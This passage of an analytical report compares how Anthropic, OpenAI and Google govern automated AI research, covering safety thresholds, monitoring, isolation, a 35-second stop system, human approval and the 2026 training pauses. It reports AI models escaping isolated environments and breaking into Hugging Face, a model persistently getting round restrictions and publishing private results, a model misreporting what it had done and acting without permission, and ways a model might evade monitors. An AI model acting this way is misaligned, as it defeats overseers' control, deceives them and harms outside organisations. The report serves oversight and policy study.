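The November 2026 finding may not have triggered compulsory review, because Anthropic based it on future models, not an existing one. Zinner notes that the company's document on Claude Mythos 5.2 judges that the model falls short of the threshold but describes even that judgement as "uncertain". On a literal reading, Anthropic does not have to get an outside review until it decides that a particular model has crossed the threshold. It could still arrange one voluntarily, as it did with METR for part of the August report. Its next regular report is due by mid-February 2027.

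Anthropic's promise to delay development in two cases also depends on this label. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In other circumstances, it says it would strongly consider a pause but does not promise one.

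Anthropic also has a separate "frontier compliance framework", a kind of document it uses to meet laws such as California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complained that it is weaker than the main policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. That omission is serious for this threshold because an automated AI researcher would be deployed internally.

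### What an argument for safety looks like

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, gives an idea of what a strong argument might contain. Its case on misalignment rests on eight claims, which act as successive lines of defence:

- Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- The misalignment that the company knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model in every setting, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely".
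- Misalignment that appears only in certain situations should cause little harm.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-dependent misalignment.
- Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unnoticed misalignment that affects everything the model does.

The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right dangers and that nobody is likely to have misaligned a model on purpose.

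The safeguards are weakest against the worst case, a model that is misaligned throughout. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2 percent chance that a model is misaligned in this way, and "somewhat likely" means a 60 percent chance that the safeguards would contain it. The chance that a model is misaligned and the safeguards fail to contain it is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and any real estimates would be hard to defend. A model that had hidden its aims from every test would probably also be good at hiding its actions from monitors, which would make the safeguards less reliable.

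Anthropic supports the claims with alignment assessments, experience with earlier models, and experiments in which it designed training to go wrong. The safeguards include automated monitoring, review of changes to code, and sandboxing, which confines a model to a restricted computing environment. The company also lists reasons for doubt, such as the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. It had Claude review the assessment, which could catch mistakes in the reasoning but adds little evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

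### Changes after the November finding

Anthropic did not announce a new policy when it declared the threshold met. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement and no entry about the finding on the company's policy page. Anthropic had removed the red-teaming goal from its roadmap on 19 October, three weeks before the finding.

Anthropic was already considering an update to keep people in charge of developing frontier models. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its 2 November filing that it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that became technically possible. If Anthropic prohibited this in its policy, the limit at the threshold would be clearer than anything in version 3.4.

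At the end of the month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced several voluntary measures that he hoped "to formalize over time". One applies directly to automated research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own over time.

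Anthropic also raised the standards it must meet before training its next frontier model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models. Before using significant new algorithms in training, it was also checking how they would affect safety and how easily people could monitor the resulting models.

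These measures are more specific than much of the policy but easier to abandon. Changing the policy requires the board's approval and an entry in the changelog, but Anthropic could end the waiting period without amending anything. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes Amodei calling the waiting period an experiment.

### OpenAI's High level

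The only safeguard that OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists for a model that reaches High in self-improvement is security controls that meet the company's High standard. An appendix gives illustrative controls, but the rule, unlike Anthropic's and Google's, doesn't specify which attackers they must stop. OpenAI mainly sees this level as a time to prepare for the next one.

A model that reaches High for cyberattacks also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI does not list this requirement for self-improvement, although a model that speeds up AI research would do most of that work inside the company.

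Other parts of the framework partly close this gap. OpenAI says it might require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High or Critical in any category, to address the risk of models acting alone for long periods. A model that is good at AI research will probably also be good at finding flaws in software, and the rules for cyberattacks would then apply to it. This has already happened with Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated in September as the company's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. But a model that is strong at research and poor at hacking would face fewer requirements than its role inside the company seems to call for.

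### OpenAI's halt rule

At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt "further development" until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would be good enough for a model at that level. The same rule applies to self-improvement, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

The halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if they don't work yet. Another part of the framework fills most of this gap by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Under the two rules, OpenAI must decide what safeguards would be enough and put them in place before going on, and it also judges whether it has met its own standard.

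"Further development" is also ambiguous. It could mean more training of the model that reached the level, or any development that model contributes to. The difference is small for a model that can design a pathogen but large for an automated AI researcher, which is built to develop other models. On the narrower reading, OpenAI could stop training the automated researcher but let it keep working on its successor.

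OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks in the same post in which it described the safeguards it required. Under the rule, a company that waits to announce the level until it has specified the safeguards may not have to halt after the announcement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company had warned weeks earlier that Astra might reach the level and was already strengthening its protections. The warning therefore probably had more effect than the formal designation.

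### OpenAI's newer safety cases

OpenAI has since adopted practices that go beyond its 2025 framework, which it is rewriting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. The company has also introduced safety cases and asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

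During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's alignment, so it relies on containment. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's post, the system automatically stops the work if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

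OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It tests how "monitorable" its models are, meaning how reliably a monitor can spot bad behaviour from their reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will cheat on this test" in its reasoning is easier to catch than one that cheats without writing it down.

All these measures apply to frontier models whether or not they have reached a self-improvement threshold, so they cover much of what the High rule leaves out. But they are company practice described in a blog post, and OpenAI can change them more easily than a commitment in its published framework.

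### Google's security levels and internal reviews

The September 2025 version of Google's framework recommended a different level of security for each of its two thresholds: about SL3 for a model that had substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could replace any team of AI researchers. Google recommended some of these measures for the whole field, because securing one company's models does little good if another company's equally capable models are easy to steal.

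Before releasing a model that has reached a threshold, Google develops safeguards, writes a safety case and submits it to an internal body, which must find it adequate. In 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models at its AI-research thresholds.

Google proposed automated monitoring of the reasoning of models that might evade oversight. It recognised that this would stop working if a model could reason about sabotage without the monitor detecting it, and said safeguards for that situation needed further research.

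### The safeguards compared

| Framework and threshold | Protecting the weights | Watching the model | Proving alignment | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025, AI R&D-4 | Required: ASL-3 security | Only as part of the affirmative case | Required: affirmative case | Required if safeguards are inadequate |
| Anthropic, 2025, AI R&D-5 | Required: at least ASL-4 security, against states | Only as part of the affirmative case | Affirmative case expected | Required if safeguards are inadequate |
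| Anthropic, 2026 | Planned: security research. Recommended to industry: about SL4 | Planned: logs of all critical development, searched by AI | Planned: alignment assessments. Recommended to industry: a strong argument. Outside review compulsory for some reports | Required only in two cases that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI, 2025, High | Required: High security standard | Nothing specific to self-improvement | Nothing specific to self-improvement | No automatic halt |
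| OpenAI, 2025, Critical | Required, but not yet specified | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Required until safeguards are specified |
| Google, 2025, acceleration | Recommended: about SL3 | Automated monitoring if a model might evade oversight | Safety case | No release until the safety case passes review |
| Google, 2025, automation | Recommended: about SL4 | As above | Safety case | As above |

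The table leaves out the voluntary measures that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in November.

### What would be enough?

None of the companies has said what evidence would justify running a fully automated AI researcher. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" but doesn't say how strong. OpenAI left its Critical safeguards to be specified later. Google requires its reviewers to find a safety case adequate but hasn't published a standard for adequacy.

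A numerical standard would have to specify how many missed sabotage attempts are acceptable. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and one action in 100,000 is an attempt at sabotage. A monitor that catches 99 percent of attempts would miss one about every ten days. That might be acceptable if engineers could always undo the damage, but not if a single missed attempt could give every later model a hidden aim. The company would also have to estimate how often its models attempt sabotage, but it can count only the attempts it detects.

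Anthropic gives two reasons for leaving the standard open. It says AI is developing too quickly to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will then be needed, and it has found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". OpenAI's framework suggests a similar difficulty. It describes the danger at the Critical level as progress so fast that current oversight can't identify and reduce new risks, so a list of current methods would do little to address it.

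Anthropic's history supports this reasoning up to a point. Its first policy called for a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute between the model it tested and a dangerous one. This precise number made the policy look stricter than it was. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish that margin and that its methods could not confidently predict it.

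But an open standard lets a company decide what is enough after it has built the model, when it has the most to lose from a delay. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. It would prefer that outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

A company could also set parts of the standard now and name in advance who will judge the rest. An outsider could check numbers such as OpenAI's 35-second limit and the share of development activity that Anthropic records. But there is still no comparable measurement of whether a model has hidden aims, and at the highest level the case for safety would depend on that more than on anything else.

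## How would those safeguards limit an autonomous AI researcher?

Different safeguards would limit different parts of an AI researcher's autonomy. A company could let the system work for three weeks without interruption in a sealed cluster, or give it wide access but have people approve every change it makes. Some safeguards mainly use computing power, while others make the system wait for people. This difference matters a great deal to a company that wants fast research.

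Anthropic's share prospectus describes future AI that will run for weeks with little or no human intervention, as The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports. The table shows which part of that autonomy each safeguard mainly limits.

| Safeguard | What it mainly limits | Main cost | Who or what does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Where copies can run | Engineering work | Mostly machines |
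| Isolation from the internet | What the system can reach | Engineering work and delays | Machines, with AI systems testing the barriers |
| Alignment tests before wider access | When a new model gets more access | Waiting time for each model | AI and people |
| Monitoring | How long the system works unobserved | Computing power | Mostly AI |
| Power to stop a run | How long the system runs | Lost work after a false alarm | People or monitors decide, machines carry it out |
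| Human approval | What the system decides and whether its results take effect | Waiting time and experts' attention | People |

### Weight security

OpenAI recommends encrypting unreleased weights, having several people approve sensitive actions and restricting what a model's environment can send out, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Restricting outgoing traffic gives defenders more time to stop a theft. If a model's weights fill a terabyte and the cluster can send out only a megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them.

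These measures hardly affect a chatbot, which never has to handle weights. But an autonomous AI researcher trains and compares models, so its experiments routinely read and write weights. The company can allow this without giving the researcher the files, by having it ask a controlled service to train or test a model and return only the results. The researcher could then run thousands of copies of itself inside the cluster but none outside it.

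The safeguards mostly add engineering work, unless the company requires human authorisation too often. Two people can easily approve the few transfers of weights out of a cluster, but they could not approve every experiment that loads the weights.

### Isolation from the internet

In its account of 18 November 2026, OpenAI describes three barriers around the models it trains: sandboxes; virtual machines that separate a model's work from the underlying computer; and network controls that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The models that test these barriers also try to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

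An isolated AI researcher can't look up a new paper, download software or consult an outside service. The company can give it stored copies of the literature and tools it needs, although someone has to keep them up to date and safe. AI research suits isolation better than most sciences because most of its experiments run on the developer's own computers, whereas a system that studied cancer would eventually need a laboratory.

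Isolation does little to limit how long the system runs or how many copies work together. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gave an example from the research stage in which 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI cited the size of such projects as one reason for stricter controls during research.

Setting up the isolation was expensive. In August OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The company had to examine research jobs one by one before letting them resume, and many that involved its Astra model had not yet resumed. Much of the expense and delay came from rebuilding systems that OpenAI had designed for less capable models, so later models may not cause the same delay. But each stronger model may find weaknesses that earlier ones missed, and the company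 would then have to rebuild again.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a broader reason for isolating models this early. It argues that risks now emerge during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face breach in July that isolation alone was not enough. In September, another of its models got past the network barriers during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

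### Tests before wider access

When OpenAI moves a model from research to internal deployment, the model gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems the company runs on.

Besides the safety review, the model undergoes two kinds of alignment test before this step, according to 日本時事新聞. One kind checks for a particular failure, such as getting round a security restriction. The other replays records of past Codex work to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. Employees who use the model through Codex are then generally expected to turn on Auto-Review, which sends potentially risky operations back to them for a decision.

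An automated AI researcher doesn't fit these stages neatly because it could run experiments in isolation, but to build its own successor it would need source code and infrastructure that a model can reach only after internal deployment. The company could put a copy of the code inside the isolated cluster and have people transfer approved changes out. The researcher could then work without a time limit and try anything inside the cluster, but people would decide which of its results took effect.

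The tests delay each new model, and the delay matters more as research speeds up. Suppose the tests take two weeks. If a generation of models takes 20 weeks to develop, the tests take up 9 percent of the 22-week cycle. If AI shortens development to four weeks, as in OpenAI's example of a fivefold speed-up, the same tests take up a third of the cycle. The company could run some tests during training, or have AI systems do more of the work, but some delay would remain.

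Some faults also appear only when people use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and persistently tried to get round restrictions on its work. The company's existing tests had missed this behaviour, which staff noticed during limited, monitored use. Faster computers can't do much to shorten the time needed to observe how a model behaves over several weeks of ordinary work.

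OpenAI also wants checks within the research stage. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposes requiring safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores on its work. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so for now the documents may fall well short of the rigour expected in aviation or nuclear power.

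### Monitoring

Monitoring limits how long a system works unobserved without necessarily limiting how long it runs. An AI researcher could run for three weeks under continuous monitoring, whereas without monitoring a cautious company might want a person to check on it every hour.

OpenAI's monitoring combines automatic detectors that run all the time, AI reviewers that examine anything suspicious more closely, and people who handle the cases that may need intervention. In August OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored, though the figure varied a lot between jobs. The estimate applies only to the inference (running a model to produce output) that OpenAI monitors, not to all of its computing, so Constantin's description of it as "a fifth of the machine" overstates it. If half of a company's research computing went to monitored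 inference, monitoring would add 10 percent to the original total.

Monitoring would reduce the number of copies of an automated AI researcher that a company could run. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing power each agent needs, a company that could run 30,000 unmonitored agents could run 25,000 monitored ones (30,000 ÷ 1.2). Each monitored agent could work almost as fast as an unmonitored one.

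Anthropic also monitors its agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, lists oversight of agents among three things the company wants the public to be able to track. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month.

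A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards. It flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for more automated review, which passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people, or about one flagged record in 2,000. This allows monitoring to keep up with so many agents, but the result depends heavily on the AI reviewers. If they wrongly dismissed only 1 percent of the flagged records, they would miss about 1,000 a week.

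### The power to stop a run

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job must include its identification number in each request for model output. The system running the model then checks with Control Room whether the job is still permitted. After a researcher or monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room refuses every further request, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds.

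The check happens where the model runs, so it doesn't depend on researchers building a working stop button into each experiment. The experiment's other software may keep running, but without the model's help. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests. This is safer than letting them through unchecked, but a fault in one service could then halt research across the company.

OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job that involves agents. This requirement could limit an automated researcher more than the stop button does. The researcher would often have to wait for approval if every new kind of experiment needed its own case, but it could start a thousand similar experiments without asking if one case covered them all.

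CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. In the September incident, before OpenAI announced Control Room, the monitoring system detected the breach within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Its August procedure had given staff 30 minutes to establish that such an alarm was false and expected them to pause the activity if they couldn't.

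Anthropic's figure of a billion decisions a month is about 370 a second. At that rate, a group of agents would make about 13,000 decisions in 35 seconds and more than 3 million in two and a half hours. This is only an illustration, since the September incident happened at another company and on a much smaller scale, but it suggests that OpenAI would gain more from deciding faster than from reducing the 35 seconds to zero.

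CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many false alarms have led to a stop. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much useful research Control Room interrupts. Stopping a run doesn't undo what the run has already done. If an AI researcher has changed the data for its successor, someone still has to find the change and remove it.

### Human approval of research decisions

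UA.News reports that Anthropic is considering a policy change to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, but it does not describe a specific rule. The most direct rule would require human approval of some research decisions.

How much the rule slowed research would depend on which decisions it covered. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. If people had to approve every engineering choice, they would interrupt the agents constantly. They would interrupt them far less if they had to approve only large training runs, changes to the goals or data used to train a successor, and wider access to a new model. An AI researcher could still make thousands of smaller decisions, but it could not build and deploy its successor alone.

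For now, a company that uses AI models for research needs people to check much of the work, even if it has no safety concerns. Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff in November 2026, according to a report listed in its *Our latest work*. None met its standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that scored highest on its capability index. The burden of compulsory approval will become clearer when the work is good enough that the company would otherwise stop checking it.

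### How human work limits the speed-up

Human involvement could limit how much automation speeds up research. If a share *h* of the research cycle still needs people and the rest runs *a* times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*a*).

Suppose a cycle used to take 100 hours, and people must still do 10 of them. If AI does the other 90 hours of work 50 times as fast, that work takes 1.8 hours. The whole cycle then takes 11.8 hours, so it is about 8.5 times as fast as before. If people must do 30 of the hours, AI does the other 70 in 1.4 hours, and the cycle takes 31.4 hours, which is only about 3.2 times as fast. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *h* for a fully automated research programme.

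| Share of the cycle that needs people | Speed-up if the rest runs 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest runs 50 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | No limit |
| 1% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

If monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed and the company has no more chips to use, a 50-fold speed-up becomes roughly 42-fold (50 ÷ 1.2). The proportional loss stays the same however fast the agents become, and the company can offset it by adding chips. But if people must do 10 percent of the work at their old speed, the speed-up can't exceed 10-fold, however many chips the company adds.

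This gives the company a strong reason to reduce the human share. With *h* at 30 percent, making the agents twice as fast would raise the speed-up only from 3.2 to 3.3, while cutting *h* to 15 percent would raise it to 6. Once AI does most of the work, the most obvious way to save time is to cut back on human approval of research.

The formula assumes that each step must wait for the one before. But agents can work on other projects while people consider a proposal, so a company with many independent projects might lose much less time. If each new model depends on the results of the last and can't start training until people have approved the plan, however, each approval delays that model and all later ones.

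Human approval might also not slow a company enough to keep it below its AI-research threshold. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, half the progress comes from growth in computing power. If that growth stayed the same and the research cycle ran 3.2 times as fast, overall progress would be about 2.1 times as fast as normal, slightly above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, even though people still did 30 percent of the original work. Including time spent waiting for experiments would lower this estimate.

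Researchers disagree about how much faster the work would have to go to double the pace of progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, guesses that labour would have to work about five times as fast. It disputes an Anthropic estimate that it interprets as requiring roughly 40 times. If AI did its part 50 times as fast, people would have to do about 18 percent of the work to hold the overall speed-up to fivefold, but only half a percent to hold it to 40-fold. A human-approval rule that looks strict enough on the 40-fold estimate would therefore fall far short on the fivefold one.

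Surveys of Anthropic's staff can't settle this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered employees' claims of twelvefold gains very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

### How many reviewers would it take?

Human approval also takes staff. As another illustration, suppose 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had at work in August, each refer one decision a day to a person, who needs five minutes to consider it. The reviews would take 2,500 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 313 people at eight hours each. If the agents referred only one in a hundred of those decisions, about three people could do the reviews.

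A large AI company could afford 313 reviewers, but it might struggle to find that many who understood frontier research well enough. Five minutes is also little time for a difficult question. If each decision took an hour, the company would need 3,750 people to review them all, or about 38 to review one in a hundred.

The company must also choose which decisions people review. If it chose one in a hundred at random, a single harmful decision would have a 99 percent chance of escaping review. A monitor that picked out the most important decisions could do far better, but the company would then have to trust the monitor. The company could instead specify in advance certain decisions that always go to a person, such as any change to a successor's training goals. An agent might still describe such a change as routine maintenance, so the company would have to enforce the rule through the systems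 that control training rather than rely on the agent's description.

Review can cause long waits even when there are enough reviewers. If reviewers work from nine to five on weekdays, a decision that comes up at a random time in the week will wait about 15 hours on average before anyone is at work to review it. Night and weekend shifts would remove most of that wait but require more staff. The agents' work would also have to be reviewable by people who had just started their shift and knew less about the project.

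### What AI can take over

Companies can use AI to run several of these safeguards. OpenAI's models already test its isolation systems by attacking them, and examine suspicious behaviour. In August OpenAI said it expected models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, and considered this crucial for safeguards to keep up with capabilities. More capable models would then strengthen the safeguards as well as increase the danger.

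Other tasks depend on what people can understand, such as deciding whether a safety case is convincing, a research direction is wise or a strange test result matters. OpenAI's September guidelines on training also call for manual review of training data, alongside checks by AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An AI researcher that produced new training data every hour would soon create more than people could read.

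AI can also help reviewers by summarising a 200-page proposal or pointing out its weakest assumptions. This shortens the review and reduces *h*, but people would then be partly approving the summary rather than the proposal. If the summary came from a model related to the one that wrote the proposal, it might leave out the same problem. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

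The guidelines recommend storing records of what agents did in a form that nobody can change later, which makes AI's help easier to trust. People could go back to the original record when a summary seemed doubtful. They could read only a small fraction of the records, but the selection would be hidden from the agents.

### Does better monitoring allow more autonomy?

The best evidence that it does comes from OpenAI's long-running model. The company paused access after the model misbehaved, then added monitoring that follows a whole run and can halt it for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around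 the safeguards.

Monitoring here let people use a system that OpenAI would otherwise have kept switched off. It also suited long runs better than asking for approval at each step, because OpenAI had found that steps could each look acceptable and together lead to something nobody would have approved. But the test used only a small set of situations, and OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind, so they might work less well against a new kind of failure.

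OpenAI ran a similar test on the records of the Hugging Face breach, during which it had not been monitoring the model. According to Business Today, the new system's alert in the test reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI again knew what had happened before it ran the test, but 30 hours would have left plenty of time to intervene.

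In both cases, people could recognise the bad behaviour once they saw it, because the model had clearly broken its restrictions. Research decisions are often harder to judge. An AI researcher might propose a new training method that makes its successor much better at mathematics but slightly less likely to admit mistakes. The proposal would break no rule, so a monitor might have nothing to report. A person would have to notice the side effect, understand its cause and decide whether it mattered.

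Reviewers who can't follow the work may approve it anyway, because the proposals come from a system with a good record, rivals are moving quickly, and a refusal is hard to justify without a specific objection. Even if they reject a few proposals, that would not prove they understood them. If they reject 5 percent roughly at random, they will approve about 95 percent of the harmful ones.

The usual measure of automation would not reveal the problem either. On Anthropic's scale, work is fully autonomous only if AI identifies a problem, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement. Work would fall below that level if a person approved every deployment, even without understanding any of them.

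Monitoring can justify some kinds of autonomy more than others. If monitors reliably catch attempts to leave a sandbox, a company can reasonably let more agents run inside it for longer. The same monitors give much less reason to let an AI researcher change how its successor learns, because the harm may be hard to recognise. The company could undo a failed experiment by deleting it, but it might not discover a bad change to training until several later models had inherited it.

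A company could test whether its reviewers understand what they approve by slipping proposals with known flaws in among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 90 percent one year and 40 percent the next, their approval would be much less valuable, even if they still spent as long on each proposal. The test would cover only flaws that someone at the company, or a trusted AI system, already knew how to create.

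The company could also refuse any change to a successor's training until a person who did not propose it can explain why it should work and what else it might affect. That would slow the research most where people understood it least. If Anthropic writes human control into its policy, it will have to decide whether the person who signs off on the work must also understand it.

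## What did safeguards cost AI development in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed parts of their AI development for safety reasons in 2026. Most of the training pauses lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, and OpenAI also cancelled a release. The companies cited their models' hacking ability, escapes from isolated environments, poor results on alignment tests, and security that needed improvement. No pause is known to have resulted from an AI-research threshold.

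### The incidents and the pauses

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn its long-running internal model, which kept trying to get round restrictions. In one case the model posted its benchmark results publicly despite an instruction to keep them private, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

A day later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face. METR investigated the breach independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI's investigation found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September another model escaped from isolation during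 training.

Anthropic had similar trouble. Claude took unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites, as IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports.

| Date | What stopped | Reason | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed 20 July | OpenAI: staff access to a long-running internal model | The model kept trying to get round restrictions | Unclear | Limited access, with closer monitoring |
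| July | OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face breach | Varied between jobs | Limited code execution returned "fairly quickly", other jobs resumed one by one |
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that fell short of new security standards | Possible Critical ability in cyberattacks | Varied, with many jobs still stopped on 18 August | Astra's release began on 3 September |
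| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The breach and Astra's abilities | Two weeks | Training resumed |
| On hold on 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment and working safeguards | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Probably its models' breaches of outside organisations | Several weeks for the training environments | Restart date unclear |
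| 20 September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | A model's escape from isolation | 11 days | Work resumed on 1 October without live internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | Permanent | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Disclosed 26 October | Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | Higher standards for security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January | Not yet begun |

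*Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI restarted its largest run. Anthropic announced its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier, according to Anadolu Agency, it had disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, so containment was probably the reason for the pause.

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October after its September pause, according to its statement of 23 October, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces. IANS dates the escape to 2 September, but OpenAI's statement gives 20 September, which also fits the 11-day pause reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

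### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came eight days after the September escape but had a different cause. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

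OpenAI said this model was not among those whose training it had paused. Sam Altman described the cancellation as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. Companies drop products that turn out worse than the ones they replace, so cancelling this model is weaker evidence of caution than holding back one that customers would have liked.

OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. If that works, the company has lost only the training that came after pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data.

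### What triggered each pause

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra came closest to how a safety framework is meant to work. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cyberattacks, and announced the next day that it was pausing any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. The threshold therefore stopped some work before OpenAI had proof that Astra had crossed it.

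It is less clear whether OpenAI applied the same threshold to the models behind the Hugging Face breach. In July, several AI safety experts argued that these models appeared to have already reached the Critical level, which would have required a halt (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this.

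The framework's wording made it unclear whether the models had crossed the threshold. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project thought the models had crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but he accepted that it might require more severe flaws than those in the breach. OpenAI paused some work after the incident but did not say that the threshold required this.

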